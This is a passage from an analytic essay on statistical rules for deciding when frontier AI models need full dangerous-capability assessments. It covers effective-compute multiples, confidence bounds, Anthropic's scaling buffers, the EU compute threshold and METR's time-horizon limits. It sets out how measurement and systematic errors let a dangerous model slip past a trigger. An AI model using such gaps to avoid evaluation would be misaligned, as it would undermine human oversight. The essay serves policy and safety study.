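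When data are scarce or vary widely, the limit can exceed the highest measured concentration. EPA then allowed assessors to use that highest measurement instead if getting more data was impracticable, but warned that the true average might be higher still. A trigger rule doesn't need this exception. EPA uses the figure to calculate how much of a chemical people take in, so an absurdly high value distorts the result. A developer only needs to know whether the bound is below 4x, so a bound of 40x has the same effect as one of 4.1x.

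Nuclear engineers use a two-part version called the 95/95 criterion. US rules limit the temperature of the metal tubes around a reactor's fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during a loss of coolant. Engineers simulate such accidents, but the simulated temperature depends on uncertain inputs. Under the criterion, they must be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay within the limit. One way to show this is to run 59 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and check that the hottest is below the limit. If more than 5% of outcomes were above the limit, the chance that all 59 stayed below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This is true whatever the shape of the temperature distribution.

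A finished model has one true multiple for a given recipe and set of tests, but that multiple varies with the choice of tests. A developer could define a range of defensible weightings of the tests, draw 59 at random and calculate the multiple under each. If all 59 multiples were below 4x, the developer could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the weightings in that range would give a multiple below 4x. This takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist, but the ordinary upper bound is still needed to account for noise in the scores.

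### What effective compute lacks

The metrology rules apply to things with a single measurable property and what OIML calls "an essentially unique true value", such as the length of a steel block. Effective compute meets these conditions only after somebody has fixed the recipe, the tests and their weights. If a model is at 2x on coding tests and 6x on biology tests, more precise measurement won't show which figure is the real one. An upper bound on their average is a poor guide to the biology figure, and biology may be where the danger is. A developer can partly solve this by calculating a bound for each risk area and assessing the model if any bound reaches the trigger.

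Measurement laboratories can also check their instruments against reference standards, which are calibrated through a chain of comparisons that ends at a national standard. The nandrolone laboratory checked its method by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples. AI developers cannot check their estimates this way, because there is no model certified to be at 4x effective compute.

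However, a developer can make something close to one. Two models trained with the baseline recipe, at 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, by definition differ in effective compute by exactly 4x. If the developer's procedure gives 3x for this pair, it is faulty. Together, the two runs would take a third of the compute that went into the new model in the running example. They would reveal errors in scoring and curve fitting, but not gains that appear only with a new recipe or at larger scale, or the effect of post-training.

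The fields also differ in how well they can estimate the size of their random errors. The nandrolone laboratory calculated a standard deviation of 0.20 from ten samples, and because ten is few, it used a factor of 1.83 from Student's t distribution instead of 1.645. AI developers may have much less data. If the 0.30 in the running example came entirely from the scatter of five baseline runs around a fitted line, the right factor would be 2.35, which would lower the waiver limit from 2.4x to 2.0x. The EPA would consider five soil samples a poor basis for an average, and Ho and colleagues estimated their slopes from only four models in each family.

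### When the error is wide

One complaint is that a developer with noisy measurements will have to assess almost everything. At a standard error of 0.60, the waiver limit is 1.5x, and even a model no better than the last assessed one has a 25% chance of getting a full assessment. At 0.84, the limit falls to 1x, and the developer would assess half of all new versions that had not improved.

The effect on the assessment schedule depends on how fast effective compute grows. At ninefold growth a year, a developer whose estimates are accurate reaches 4x after seven and a half months, 2.4x after five, and 1.5x after a little over two. At 81-fold growth, it reaches 2.4x after about ten weeks and 1.5x after about five. A full assessment takes around a month, so at five-week intervals the team would hardly finish one before the next was due.

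Defenders of the rule can reply that it is meant to make developers bear the consequences of their own imprecision, which they can reduce by measuring better, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes for manufacturers. This is a good answer when the noise comes from short tests or sloppy conditions. It is weaker when the noise comes from a shortage of large baseline runs, because those runs may cost more than the assessments they would save.

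Another answer is to measure in two stages. *Statistical methods*, a standard on checking measured values against limits, describes adding a second stage to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. In the running example, the first result of 3.0x is above the waiver limit of 2.4x, so the developer would repeat the whole measurement three times and compare the average of all four results with 3.1x, the higher limit allowed by the average's smaller error. But this gives the developer two chances to pass, so the probability of missing a model truly at 4x rises from 5% to about 9%. Using a 97.5% bound at each stage keeps the total probability of a miss at or below 5%. This also lowers the two limits to 2.2x and 2.98x, so a model that again averaged 3.0x would narrowly fail.

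Sometimes the noise will be too large for either remedy to fix. The multiple then has almost no influence on the decision, so the developer might as well assess its models on a fixed schedule and skip estimating the multiple.

### Errors outside the bound

A narrow bound can do more harm than a wide one if it omits systematic error. Suppose that a fault in the method makes a true 4x model come out at 3x on average. With a standard error of 0.30, the developer then misses such a model 25% of the time, five times as often as the rule promises. If it halves the random error without finding the fault, the waiver limit rises to 3.1x and it misses the model 61% of the time. Its measurements have become more precise and its decisions much worse. (The point-estimate rule would do worse still, with misses of 83% and 97%.)

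This danger also exists in other fields. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises. EPA cautions that if the most contaminated part of a site has not been sampled properly, an upper limit calculated from a normal distribution can fall below the true average. Anthropic's version of effective compute has a similar gap because it covers only the pretrained model and omits post-training gains.

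Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing a finished system can establish a lower bound on what it can do but never an upper one, because better prompting, tools or training may always reveal more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws, but with new software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The upper bound in the trigger rule is a statistical limit on the ratio between two measured performances, and it does not measure how much either model could do with better tools. If the tests bring out less of the new model's ability than of the old one's, the whole interval will be too low.

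Their argument is a serious objection to treating a low multiple as evidence of safety. It is a weaker objection to a rule for deciding when to run a full assessment, because that assessment includes a more determined attempt to draw out the model's abilities. But the developer should not describe a 95% bound as 95% confidence that the model has gained no dangerous skill.

Developers who know the direction of an omitted error should correct the estimate. If post-training probably added a factor of 1.3, for instance, the estimate rises from 3.0x to 3.9x and the upper bound rises to 6.4x. Developers who know only the rough size of an error can add it to the stated uncertainty. An allowance of 0.20 for systematic error raises the standard error from 0.30 to 0.36 and lowers the waiver limit to 2.2x. With the fault described above, this cuts misses from 25% to 15%, still three times the stated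 rate. The size of the allowance is a judgement, and one developer may choose 0.20 where another chooses 0.50.

The developer can also estimate the multiple by several methods and act on the highest upper bound. If at least one method is sound, the chance of a miss at 4x is no more than 5%, and the developer doesn't need to know which method it is. However, this leads to more needless assessments. With three sound methods whose errors are independent and equal to 0.30, the developer assesses 58% of the models at 2x instead of 25%. In practice the methods will share much of their data, so both the increase and the protection will be smaller. For example, three methods that all ignore post-training will all make the same mistake.

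A regulator might prefer to set a minimum standard error, which would apply even when a developer's data gave a smaller one. An optimiser fault like the one behind the Chinchilla intervals shows the need for this. It would shrink the standard error from 0.30 to 0.006 and raise the waiver limit to 3.96x, so a developer whose method turned a true 4x into 3.0x would skip the assessment. With a minimum of 0.20, the waiver limit cannot rise above 2.9x, and the same developer would have to assess the model. The drawback is that reducing the error below the minimum would not raise a developer's waiver limit any further. A regulator could restore some of the incentive to improve estimates by lowering the minimum for developers whose earlier intervals proved accurate when they later trained larger baseline models.

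## Margins built into the trigger

The upper-bound rule depends on a standard error, which the developer may estimate wrongly. A policy can avoid this by setting the trigger a fixed margin below the value that the rule protects. The simplest way is to lower the trigger from 4x to 3x and keep comparing it with the point estimate. The model in the running example then just barely needs a full assessment. On the example curve, a score of 59.54 gives 2.999x before rounding, so the policy should also specify how many figures to keep.

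### Three places for a margin

Lowering the trigger leaves room for error in the estimated effective-compute multiple. With a 3x trigger, a developer can underestimate a true 4x increase by a quarter and still assess the model. A lower trigger does not help if the full assessment's tests are too weak to find a dangerous skill.

A developer can also build the margin into the full assessment by designing the dangerous-capability tests to give warning while a model is still some way short of being dangerous. This safety buffer allows for capability growth between full assessments, including extra growth when a low compute estimate delays the next one, but it helps only if someone eventually runs the tests.

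A shorter calendar limit catches gains that the multiple leaves out, such as those from post-training, and it still applies when the multiple is badly wrong. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to more computation, 2.8 to better algorithms, and 3 to post-training, the last an informal guess. At that rate, post-training multiplies effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

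A calendar limit can also make a lower trigger redundant. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer on trend reaches 3x after six months. If the developer must already reassess every six months, lowering the trigger from 4x to 3x changes nothing unless a model runs ahead of the trend. If growth is 81-fold a year, the lower trigger brings the assessment forward from 3.8 months to three. The calendar limit gives weaker protection at that rate, because effective compute can grow ninefold in six months.

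### The 4x interval and the 6x buffer

In version 1.0, Anthropic combined a 4x interval between evaluations with a 6x safety buffer and a three-month calendar limit. To see how the interval and buffer work together, suppose the last fully assessed model had an effective compute of 10²⁵ operations and fell just short of triggering the warning. Real danger then begins at 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The next evaluation is due at 4 × 10²⁵, where the warning is triggered, so the developer can still increase effective compute by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before reaching the danger level.

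That slack was already meant to let training continue safely during the evaluations, which is why Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. If a run reaches 4x after two months and continues at the same rate, it reaches about 6x a month later. A full assessment takes around a month, so the training alone would use up the slack.

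If training stops during the tests, the whole factor of 1.5 is available for measurement error. Its natural logarithm is 0.405, or 1.35 standard errors in the running example. A model measured at exactly 4x therefore has about a 9% chance of truly exceeding 6x, if every value of ln M was equally plausible beforehand. To lower that chance to 5%, the standard error would have to be about 0.25.

The table shows what happens if effective compute grows during a month of tests. The estimate is 4x at the start, and the standard error is 0.30 throughout.

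| Growth during the month | Slack left for measurement error | Chance that the true multiple exceeds 6x at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50x | 9% |
| At ninefold a year | 1.25x | 23% |
| At 35-fold a year | 1.12x | 36% |
| At 81-fold a year | 1.04x | 45% |
| A two-month run continues for a third month | none | 50% |

These probabilities assume that the last assessed model was right at the warning level, so they don't apply to a typical model. The margin is thin only when the last assessed model was close to that level. If it was a factor of 2 below, danger begins at 12x, and a new model measured at 4x has only about a 0.01% chance of being past that point when the tests start.

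The buffer also makes a missed assessment less risky. In the running example, the model has a 17% chance of being at 4x or more but only a 1% chance of being past 6x. A developer with a sound 6x buffer could reasonably tolerate more missed assessments than one whose tests give warning only at the danger level.

Anthropic also planned what to do if the buffer was the wrong size. If it was too wide, so that a warning went off much too early and a closer look confirmed that the model was not near the danger level, staff would pause training, build new tests and revise the policy. If it was too narrow and a model had already passed the danger level during training, they would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. That response depends on somebody noticing that the model has passed the danger level,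 so a buffer that is too narrow could lead to something worse than losing the model.

### Establishing the size of the buffer

To build a 6x buffer, a developer has to know how a dangerous model and a model with a sixth of its effective compute would each score on a test. On the example curve, a sixfold difference in effective compute corresponds to 15.6 points. But that curve describes general performance, which may rise at a different rate from the skill in question, and the developer has no dangerous model to test, so it can't measure the higher score.

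For autonomous capabilities, Anthropic used a pass mark instead. It planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as exploiting a security flaw in a server. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the warning. Anthropic called the 50% mark conservative and said it chose that mark to implement the buffer. But it gave no calculation linking 50% to a factor of six, so the true buffer could have been 3x or 20x.

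Uncertainty about the buffer adds to uncertainty about the multiple. Suppose the best estimate of the buffer is 6x, with a standard error of 0.40 in its natural logarithm. The combined standard error is then 0.50, and the chance that a model measured at 4x is already past the danger level rises from 9% to 21%, even if no training takes place during the tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its evaluations in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

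The reassurance is reasonable for skills that improve smoothly, because a developer can see a model approaching the danger level over several assessments and does not need to know the exact distance. But a buffer matters most when a skill appears suddenly, and past smooth improvement is little help in that case. The admission also undermines the original design, which relied on the gap between 4x and 6x as its buffer, because in at least one domain Anthropic did not know whether the 6x figure was right.

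### Forecasts in place of a number

Anthropic removed the 6x buffer from its policy in the same month. In the changelog for version 2.2, it explained that new research could make specific methods outdated and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer needed. It still described a buffer of known size as "an aspirational goal".

Under the new rules, staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger level unless widely accessible post-training methods advanced surprisingly fast. They had to leave a margin for the possibility that someone would fine-tune or steal the model in the months after testing, and to make informal forecasts of further improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. The rules still required a margin, but staff now judged its size separately for each model. They can make it wider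 when progress is fast, but outsiders can no longer check whether it is wide enough.

For automated AI research, Anthropic set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company believed that a model that had not reached this checkpoint could not have reached the danger levels beyond it. Staff could test for the checkpoint directly, without extrapolating a curve. But the amount of effective compute between the checkpoint and the danger levels was as uncertain as the old buffer.

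If a model was only just below a danger level, the Responsible Scaling Officer can allow less than 4x of further training, which amounts to a margin that adjusts to the last result. Suppose the full assessment suggests that the model would become dangerous after a b-fold increase in effective compute. With a standard error of 0.30, the developer must stop at an estimated increase of b/1.64 to be 95% confident of staying below that point. If b is 4, the limit is 2.4x, and if b is 2, it is 1.2x. If b is 1.5, the limit falls below 1x, so no further training is allowed.

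Those limits are stricter than necessary for a developer that is only continuing the same training run. It can count the additional operations instead of inferring them from test scores, which removes most of the measurement error. The harder problem is b, because Anthropic said its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence. Version 2.2 also left the decision to the officer, who "may choose" a lower limit but could also keep the usual 4x.

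### A fixed margin compared with an upper bound

A trigger lowered from T to T′ gives the same protection as a 95% upper bound at only one value of the standard error,

s = ln(T/T′) / 1.645.

For 4x and 3x, this is 0.288/1.645, or about 0.17. The fixed margin is too small for 95% protection when the standard error is larger than this, and larger than necessary when the standard error is smaller. The table compares the two rules. The upper-bound rule always misses 5% of the models that are truly at 4x.

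| Standard error of ln M | Estimate at which the upper-bound rule requires an assessment | True 4x models missed with a 3x trigger | True 2x models assessed with a 3x trigger | True 2x models assessed with the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.4x | 0.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.17 | 3.0x | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 2.4x | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 1.5x | 32% | 25% | 69% |

The overprotection at small standard errors affects models between 3x and 4x. At a standard error of 0.10, a developer with a 3x trigger assesses 74% of the models that are truly at 3.2x, while the upper-bound rule would require it to assess only 28%. The fixed rule therefore gives a developer no credit for paying for precise measurements. It is also too lenient when measurements are noisy, since at a standard error of 0.60 the developer misses almost a third of the models that are truly at 4x.

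The fixed rule, however, is hard to get wrong. Anyone who has the estimate can compare it with 3x without checking how the developer resampled its data or whether an optimiser converged. The Chinchilla fault would shrink the standard error from 0.30 to 0.006, which would raise the waiver limit under the upper-bound rule to 3.96x but leave a fixed 3x trigger unchanged.

A fixed margin also protects better against some systematic errors. With the fault that makes true 4x models come out at 3x on average, a 3x trigger catches half of them, whatever the standard error. The upper-bound rule catches 75% of them if the standard error is 0.30, but only 39% if it is 0.15. A fixed margin is therefore most useful to developers with small random errors and poorly understood systematic ones. That probably describes a laboratory with long tests and few baseline runs, although scatter in those runs may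 make its random error larger than it realizes.

A fixed 3x trigger helps the people who run the assessments plan ahead. A developer can use its compute budget and its experiments with the new recipe to forecast roughly when a model will reach 3x, and book specialists and outside evaluators for that month. It can't forecast the upper bound as well, because the width of the interval depends on scores it doesn't have yet. Regulators can also plan around a fixed number. If estimates are accurate, a 3x trigger requires only about a quarter more assessments than a 4x trigger.

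A policy could also combine the two rules, requiring an assessment if the estimate is at least 3x *or* the upper bound is at least 4x. This is the same as the upper-bound rule with a minimum standard error of about 0.17. In the running example, the upper bound of 4.9x triggers an assessment whether or not 2.999x counts as 3x.

### When margins accumulate

A developer that uses several margins may not know how much protection they add up to. In version 1.0, besides the 4x interval and the pass mark, Anthropic chose tasks that were simpler than full autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It counted one success in ten tries as a pass, so a model that succeeded in 7% of its attempts at each task would pass about half of the tasks. It also defined the danger level to include whatever a model could do after further post-training costing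 up to 1% of its total training cost. Each choice is sensible by itself, but nobody could say what factor of effective compute they amounted to together.

Combined margins are easier to analyse when both apply to the multiple itself. Suppose one committee lowers the trigger to 3x, and another then requires developers to compare the trigger with the 95% upper bound. With a standard error of 0.30, the developer must assess any model with an estimate of 1.8x or more. It misses only 0.5% of the models that are truly at 4x, a tenth of the stated 5%, but assesses 62% of those at 2x instead of 25%. By the break-even formula, the combined margins are justified if a missed assessment is more than 200 times as bad as a needless one. Some people may hold that view, but neither committee chose that ratio.

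Part of the excess comes from multiplying separate margins for independent random errors, which partly cancel. A developer facing two such errors, each with a standard error of 0.30, needs a single 95% margin of 2.0x for their combined error of 0.42. Multiplying separate 95% margins of 1.64x for each error gives 2.7x, which would lower a 4x trigger to 1.5x instead of 2.0x. Predictable growth does not cancel, so the developer has to allow for it in full.

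The opposite mistake is to use the same margin twice. In the 2023 design, the training team could use the 1.5x slack to keep training during the evaluations, while the measurement team relied on it to absorb noise in the effective-compute multiple. Each use might fit within the slack on its own, but together they could take the model past 6x.

A developer can avoid both mistakes by writing down what each part of the buffer is for. If the buffer is 6x, a month of tests at ninefold annual growth takes a factor of 1.20, and a 95% margin for a standard error of 0.30 takes 1.64. The interval between assessments can then be at most

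6 / (1.20 × 1.64) = 3.0x.

Lowering the interval from 4x to 3x would thus have been about enough to fix the original design at that rate of growth. At 81-fold growth, the interval would need to be 2.5x. Allowing another factor of 1.3 for three months of uncounted post-training gains would reduce the 3x interval to 2.3x. Anthropic suggested that higher levels of risk might call for a more conservative buffer to account for the pace of post-training.

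All of this depends on the buffer being 6x. If the buffer is 3x, the same allowances leave an interval of 1.5x, and no trigger between 3x and 4x is safe for a model that narrowly passed its last assessment.

### The EU's 30% tolerance

European regulators handle measurement error differently, and their threshold uses a quantity that is easier to measure. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The threshold applies to raw training compute, so algorithmic improvements do not count towards it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to estimate that compute. They do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

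A provider may use any method as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate within "an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make an estimate before training ends. The Commission doesn't attach a confidence level to the 30%.

The wording defines the tolerance as a percentage of the reported figure. Suppose a provider reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. Thirty per cent of that is 0.27 × 10²⁵, so the true figure may be anywhere from 0.63 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the provider can be 17% over the threshold with an estimate that meets the standard. If the tolerance were 30% of the *true* figure instead, the true figure could be as high as 1.29 × 10²⁵. Under the actual wording, only an estimate of about 0.77 × 10²⁵ or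 less rules out a model above the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a provider's duties depend on the estimate itself, not on the upper end of this range. If the estimate is at or above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider need not notify, even if the upper end of the range is above the threshold, but must closely monitor its actual and expected use of compute in case the total crosses the threshold later. The 30% therefore limits how inaccurate an estimate may be, whereas a guard band would move the point at which the provider has to act.

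An overshoot of 17% is small compared with the threshold's other weaknesses. By Erben and colleagues' figures, the training compute of notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, so 17% is five or six weeks of growth. A stricter tolerance would make the measurement of training compute more exact, but compute would still be an imperfect proxy for capabilities, as the Commission acknowledges.

Meeting even a 30% tolerance takes some care. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, or it can multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and by six. For 23 models where both estimates were possible, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That comparison used published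 details, and a provider should get more accurate estimates from its own records. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple parameter formula came within about 6% of a more detailed calculation.

The researchers recommend reporting both estimates and using their harmonic mean. If the methods gave 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.26 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the provider would have to notify the Commission, which it would not have to do if it had used only the first method. But the harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate, so it is an odd choice for a rule meant to identify models above a threshold.

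A regulator who applied the 30% standard to effective compute would require more precision than many developers could honestly claim. In the running example, where the standard error is 0.30 in the natural logarithm, the true multiple is within 30% of the estimate only about 69% of the time.

The guidelines also contain a trigger based on a ratio. If another company modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original's training compute, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The ratio does not apply to the original developer's own later changes, which count as part of the same model. The Commission reasons that a modification this large changes the model significantly, in a way the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen in its risk assessment.

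Errors in a ratio can accumulate. A company that estimates its modification at 0.30 of the original model's compute is below the limit of 0.33. But if its own compute is 30% higher than estimated and the original's is 30% lower, the true ratio is 0.56. To stay within the limit even with errors that large, the company needs an estimated ratio of 0.18 or less. The rule has a larger gap because it counts only operations. Most of the fine-tuning techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would stay far below the limit, however much they improved the model.

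If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. This is stricter than the limit for a company that knows or can estimate the compute. For example, if the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the ordinary limit would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, five times as high.

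## Full reassessment when a model cannot be placed on the curve

The Commission provides a substitute figure for companies that have no estimate of the original model's compute. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has no such provision for effective compute. Upper bounds and margins don't help when no definite point on the baseline curve matches the new model, because both start from an estimate. A policy can require a full assessment of every such off-curve model, but it then has to define "off-curve" by tests that staff can apply. Otherwise, the officer will be deciding case by case again.

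### Five tests for an off-curve model

*The score is higher than the baseline ever reaches.* Suppose that on one test the baseline recipe scores 50% at 10²⁵ operations and levels off towards 70%, with the remaining gap halving at every tenfold increase in compute. A score of 56.8% corresponds to 4x that compute, 69% to about 21,000x and 69.5% to about 210,000x. The baseline cannot reach 72% with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the compute-equivalent gain is undefined or, informally, infinite. The model is plainly past the 4x trigger, but an undefined multiple does not literally meet it, so the policy should state that such a multiple counts as 4x or more.

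Placing a model is harder when the test is saturated. If the old model answers 97% of the questions correctly, the new one 98%, and the last 2% are faulty, the new model could have 1.5x or 400x the old one's effective compute. A loss below the fitted floor means that the fit is wrong or that the test text leaked into the training data, because the true floor is a property of the dataset and no model can legitimately get below it. Wrong fits are quite possible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a replication of earlier scaling laws in which the fitted floors ranged from 1.68 to 2.01 on two datasets.

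*The interval has no upper end.* In the running example, this happens by Fieller's theorem once the standard error of the exponent exceeds 51%. At 60%, the 95% confidence set contains every multiple from 1.4x upwards. It also contains values below 0.003x, which correspond to a curve that slopes the wrong way. The developer can then honestly report only "at least 1.4x".

The 51% limit assumes that the developer knows the size of its noise. If the developer estimates the noise from the scatter of the baseline runs around a fitted line, the limit drops to 31% with five runs, 23% with four and 8% with three. A developer with three baseline runs will therefore often have no upper end. The upper-bound rule already requires an assessment in that case, but a rule based on the point estimate does not.

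*The model is too far beyond the largest baseline run.* Gundlach and colleagues show how much distance matters. When they fixed the curve at 10¹⁶ operations, a 25% change in the difference in slope gave total gains from 485x to 35,860x. When they left the curve's coefficient unchanged, which amounts to fixing the curve at a single operation, the same 25% change gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million.

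A developer can turn this into a distance limit. If the slope might be a quarter lower beyond the last baseline run, a model that appears to be d times beyond that run could be d^(4/3) times beyond it. This error stays within one standard error of the running example, a factor of 1.35, only up to a distance of about 2.5. The new model in the example appears to be 3.0 times beyond the last baseline run, so it exceeds the limit, and its true multiple could be 4.3x. Because the curve in the example ends at the last fully assessed model, a distance limit of 2.5 is equivalent to a 2.5x trigger, and a limit of 4 or more would have no effect.

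*The tests give incompatible multiples.* A model might come out at 2x on a general science test and 9x on a biology test. With equal weights the average is 4.2x, and with three-quarters of the weight on general science it is 2.9x, almost the same as in the running example. If the logarithm of each multiple has a standard error of 0.42, the equally weighted average has the usual standard error of 0.30, and the difference between the two logarithms has a standard error of 0.60. The logarithms of 2 and 9 are 1.50 apart, or 2.5 standard errors, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. At the 95% level, two such tests conflict if one multiple is more than 3.2 times the other.

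That cut-off works for a single pair of tests. If ten tests measured the same true multiple, at least one pair would exceed the cut-off by chance more than half the time. A developer with many tests should compare the total scatter in the results with the scatter expected from noise alone.

*The training differs in kind.* Suppose the new model has had long reinforcement learning, which rewards its successes on practice problems, and can reason at length before it answers. It scores 59.54 with a short allowance of computation per question and 68 with a long one. On the example curve those scores correspond to 3.0x and 7.9x, and the baseline series can't show which allowance is right, because the baseline models never learned to use the extra time. A cut-off based on the share of training compute spent on new methods would be easy to apply but unreliable, since most of the fine-tuning techniques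 that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A better test is whether the developer has put at least some baseline models through the same stages. Under version 2.2's definition, the new model could be on the curve after pretraining while the product people use is off it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the end of METR's scale

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and in May 2026 it ran out of them. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (also reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude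 Mythos*). "At least 16 hours" refers to roughly the point where measurements become unreliable, not to a statistical lower bound, since the interval starts well below 16.

METR had anticipated this problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the added tasks were soon not hard enough for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its time horizon as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside that one, so METR's data could not show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, as the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger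 boat (benchmark), METR* had predicted.

People filled the gap with guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, extrapolated to 87 hours, far above the top of METR's interval. Benjamin Todd's blog reports that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's capability index, while Anthropic's own version of the index seemed to show six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader objected that both claims rested on the same data. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus urged readers to calm down. He had a point, because a model beyond the top of a scale may be only slightly beyond it.

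To see how these readings affect a trigger, suppose Anthropic had fully assessed the previous model and that effective compute grows ninefold a year. An on-trend step of 2.2 months is then a 1.5x increase, six months of progress is 3.0x, and eight months is 4.3x. This conversion is crude because neither the index nor the horizon measures effective compute. Informed people looking at the same model would have disagreed about whether it needed an assessment, and METR's measurement could not have resolved the disagreement.

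### Why assess by default

A waiver requires evidence that the step was small, and that evidence is missing for an off-curve model. An officer can truthfully write that there is no evidence of a fourfold increase, but that would also be true if nobody had tested the model.

Without a usable measurement, the developer has only its prior. Suppose it expects new models to be around 2.5x, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in the logarithm. The chance of 4x or more is then 12%, and by the break-even rule the developer should assess the model if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a needless assessment. But that prior describes ordinary models, and if an unfamiliar recipe doubles the standard deviation to 0.80, the chance of 4x or more rises to 28% and the break-even ratio falls to 2.6. The chance of 8x or more rises from 0.2% to 7%.

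There is some reason to widen the prior for new recipes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in small experiments, and that some algorithms could even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A developer would learn little about such an algorithm from small runs. This argument doesn't apply when a model is off the curve only because the developer trained three baseline models instead of eight, since the developer's budget is not evidence about the size of the step.

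One objection is that the default will apply to every new frontier model. This is largely true for models with new kinds of post-training and for any developer with a short baseline. In the running example, bringing the new model within 2.5 times the largest baseline run would take a baseline run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 80% of the compute that went into the new model. Few companies would use that much compute to avoid a month of testing. But if the tests for whether a model is on the curve are reasonable and nearly every model fails them, the problem is the measurement. It would be worse to waive assessments based on that measurement than to admit that it doesn't work.

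The default may also burden developers for novelty rather than danger. A developer that changes its architecture to make training cheaper could leave the curve without making the model any more capable, and would then face a month of extra work that a rival training the old recipe for longer would avoid. That extra work falls on research that most people would want to encourage. It is limited, because the new recipe can become the next baseline, so the developer should have to do it only once per recipe rather than for every model.

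A third complaint, that the measurement becomes pointless if the developer assesses every model it can't place, holds only if nearly all models are off the curve. If a company produces ten candidate versions a year, of which seven are routine updates that it can place below 2x and three use new methods, the measurement still saves it seven assessments. The company can no longer use the measurement to decide whether to assess the other three, which matter most, but it was never reliable for those.

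### The act-as-though rule and Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 already had a rule for missing evidence at the next stage, the full assessment. If that assessment left doubt about whether a model had passed a danger level, Anthropic would act as though it had, raising its safeguards to the next level and running a further assessment to check that the model didn't need the level above that. A footnote warns that there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a danger level but the company can't rule out the risk.

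That period came within days of the policy taking effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, one step above the baseline used for all its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The relevant danger level was being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for even stronger protections, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust the new ones if further tests showed that the model was below that level.

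Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a choice to err on the side of caution, and says the company had begun preparing before it had a model that needed the protections. But the policy also required the higher protections for any model that Anthropic could not show to be sufficiently far below the level. A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how reaching the level differs from being treated as having reached it. The protections were the same in both cases, so it made no difference to users or attackers. The difference was that a provisional decision could later be reversed without anyone having to explain how a dangerous model had become safe.

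The case shows that a company can take expensive precautions while uncertain, without claiming more than it knows. The protections included more than 100 security controls, along with filters that used extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. A full assessment of an off-curve model costs less than these protections and provides information about the model, which safeguards alone do not.

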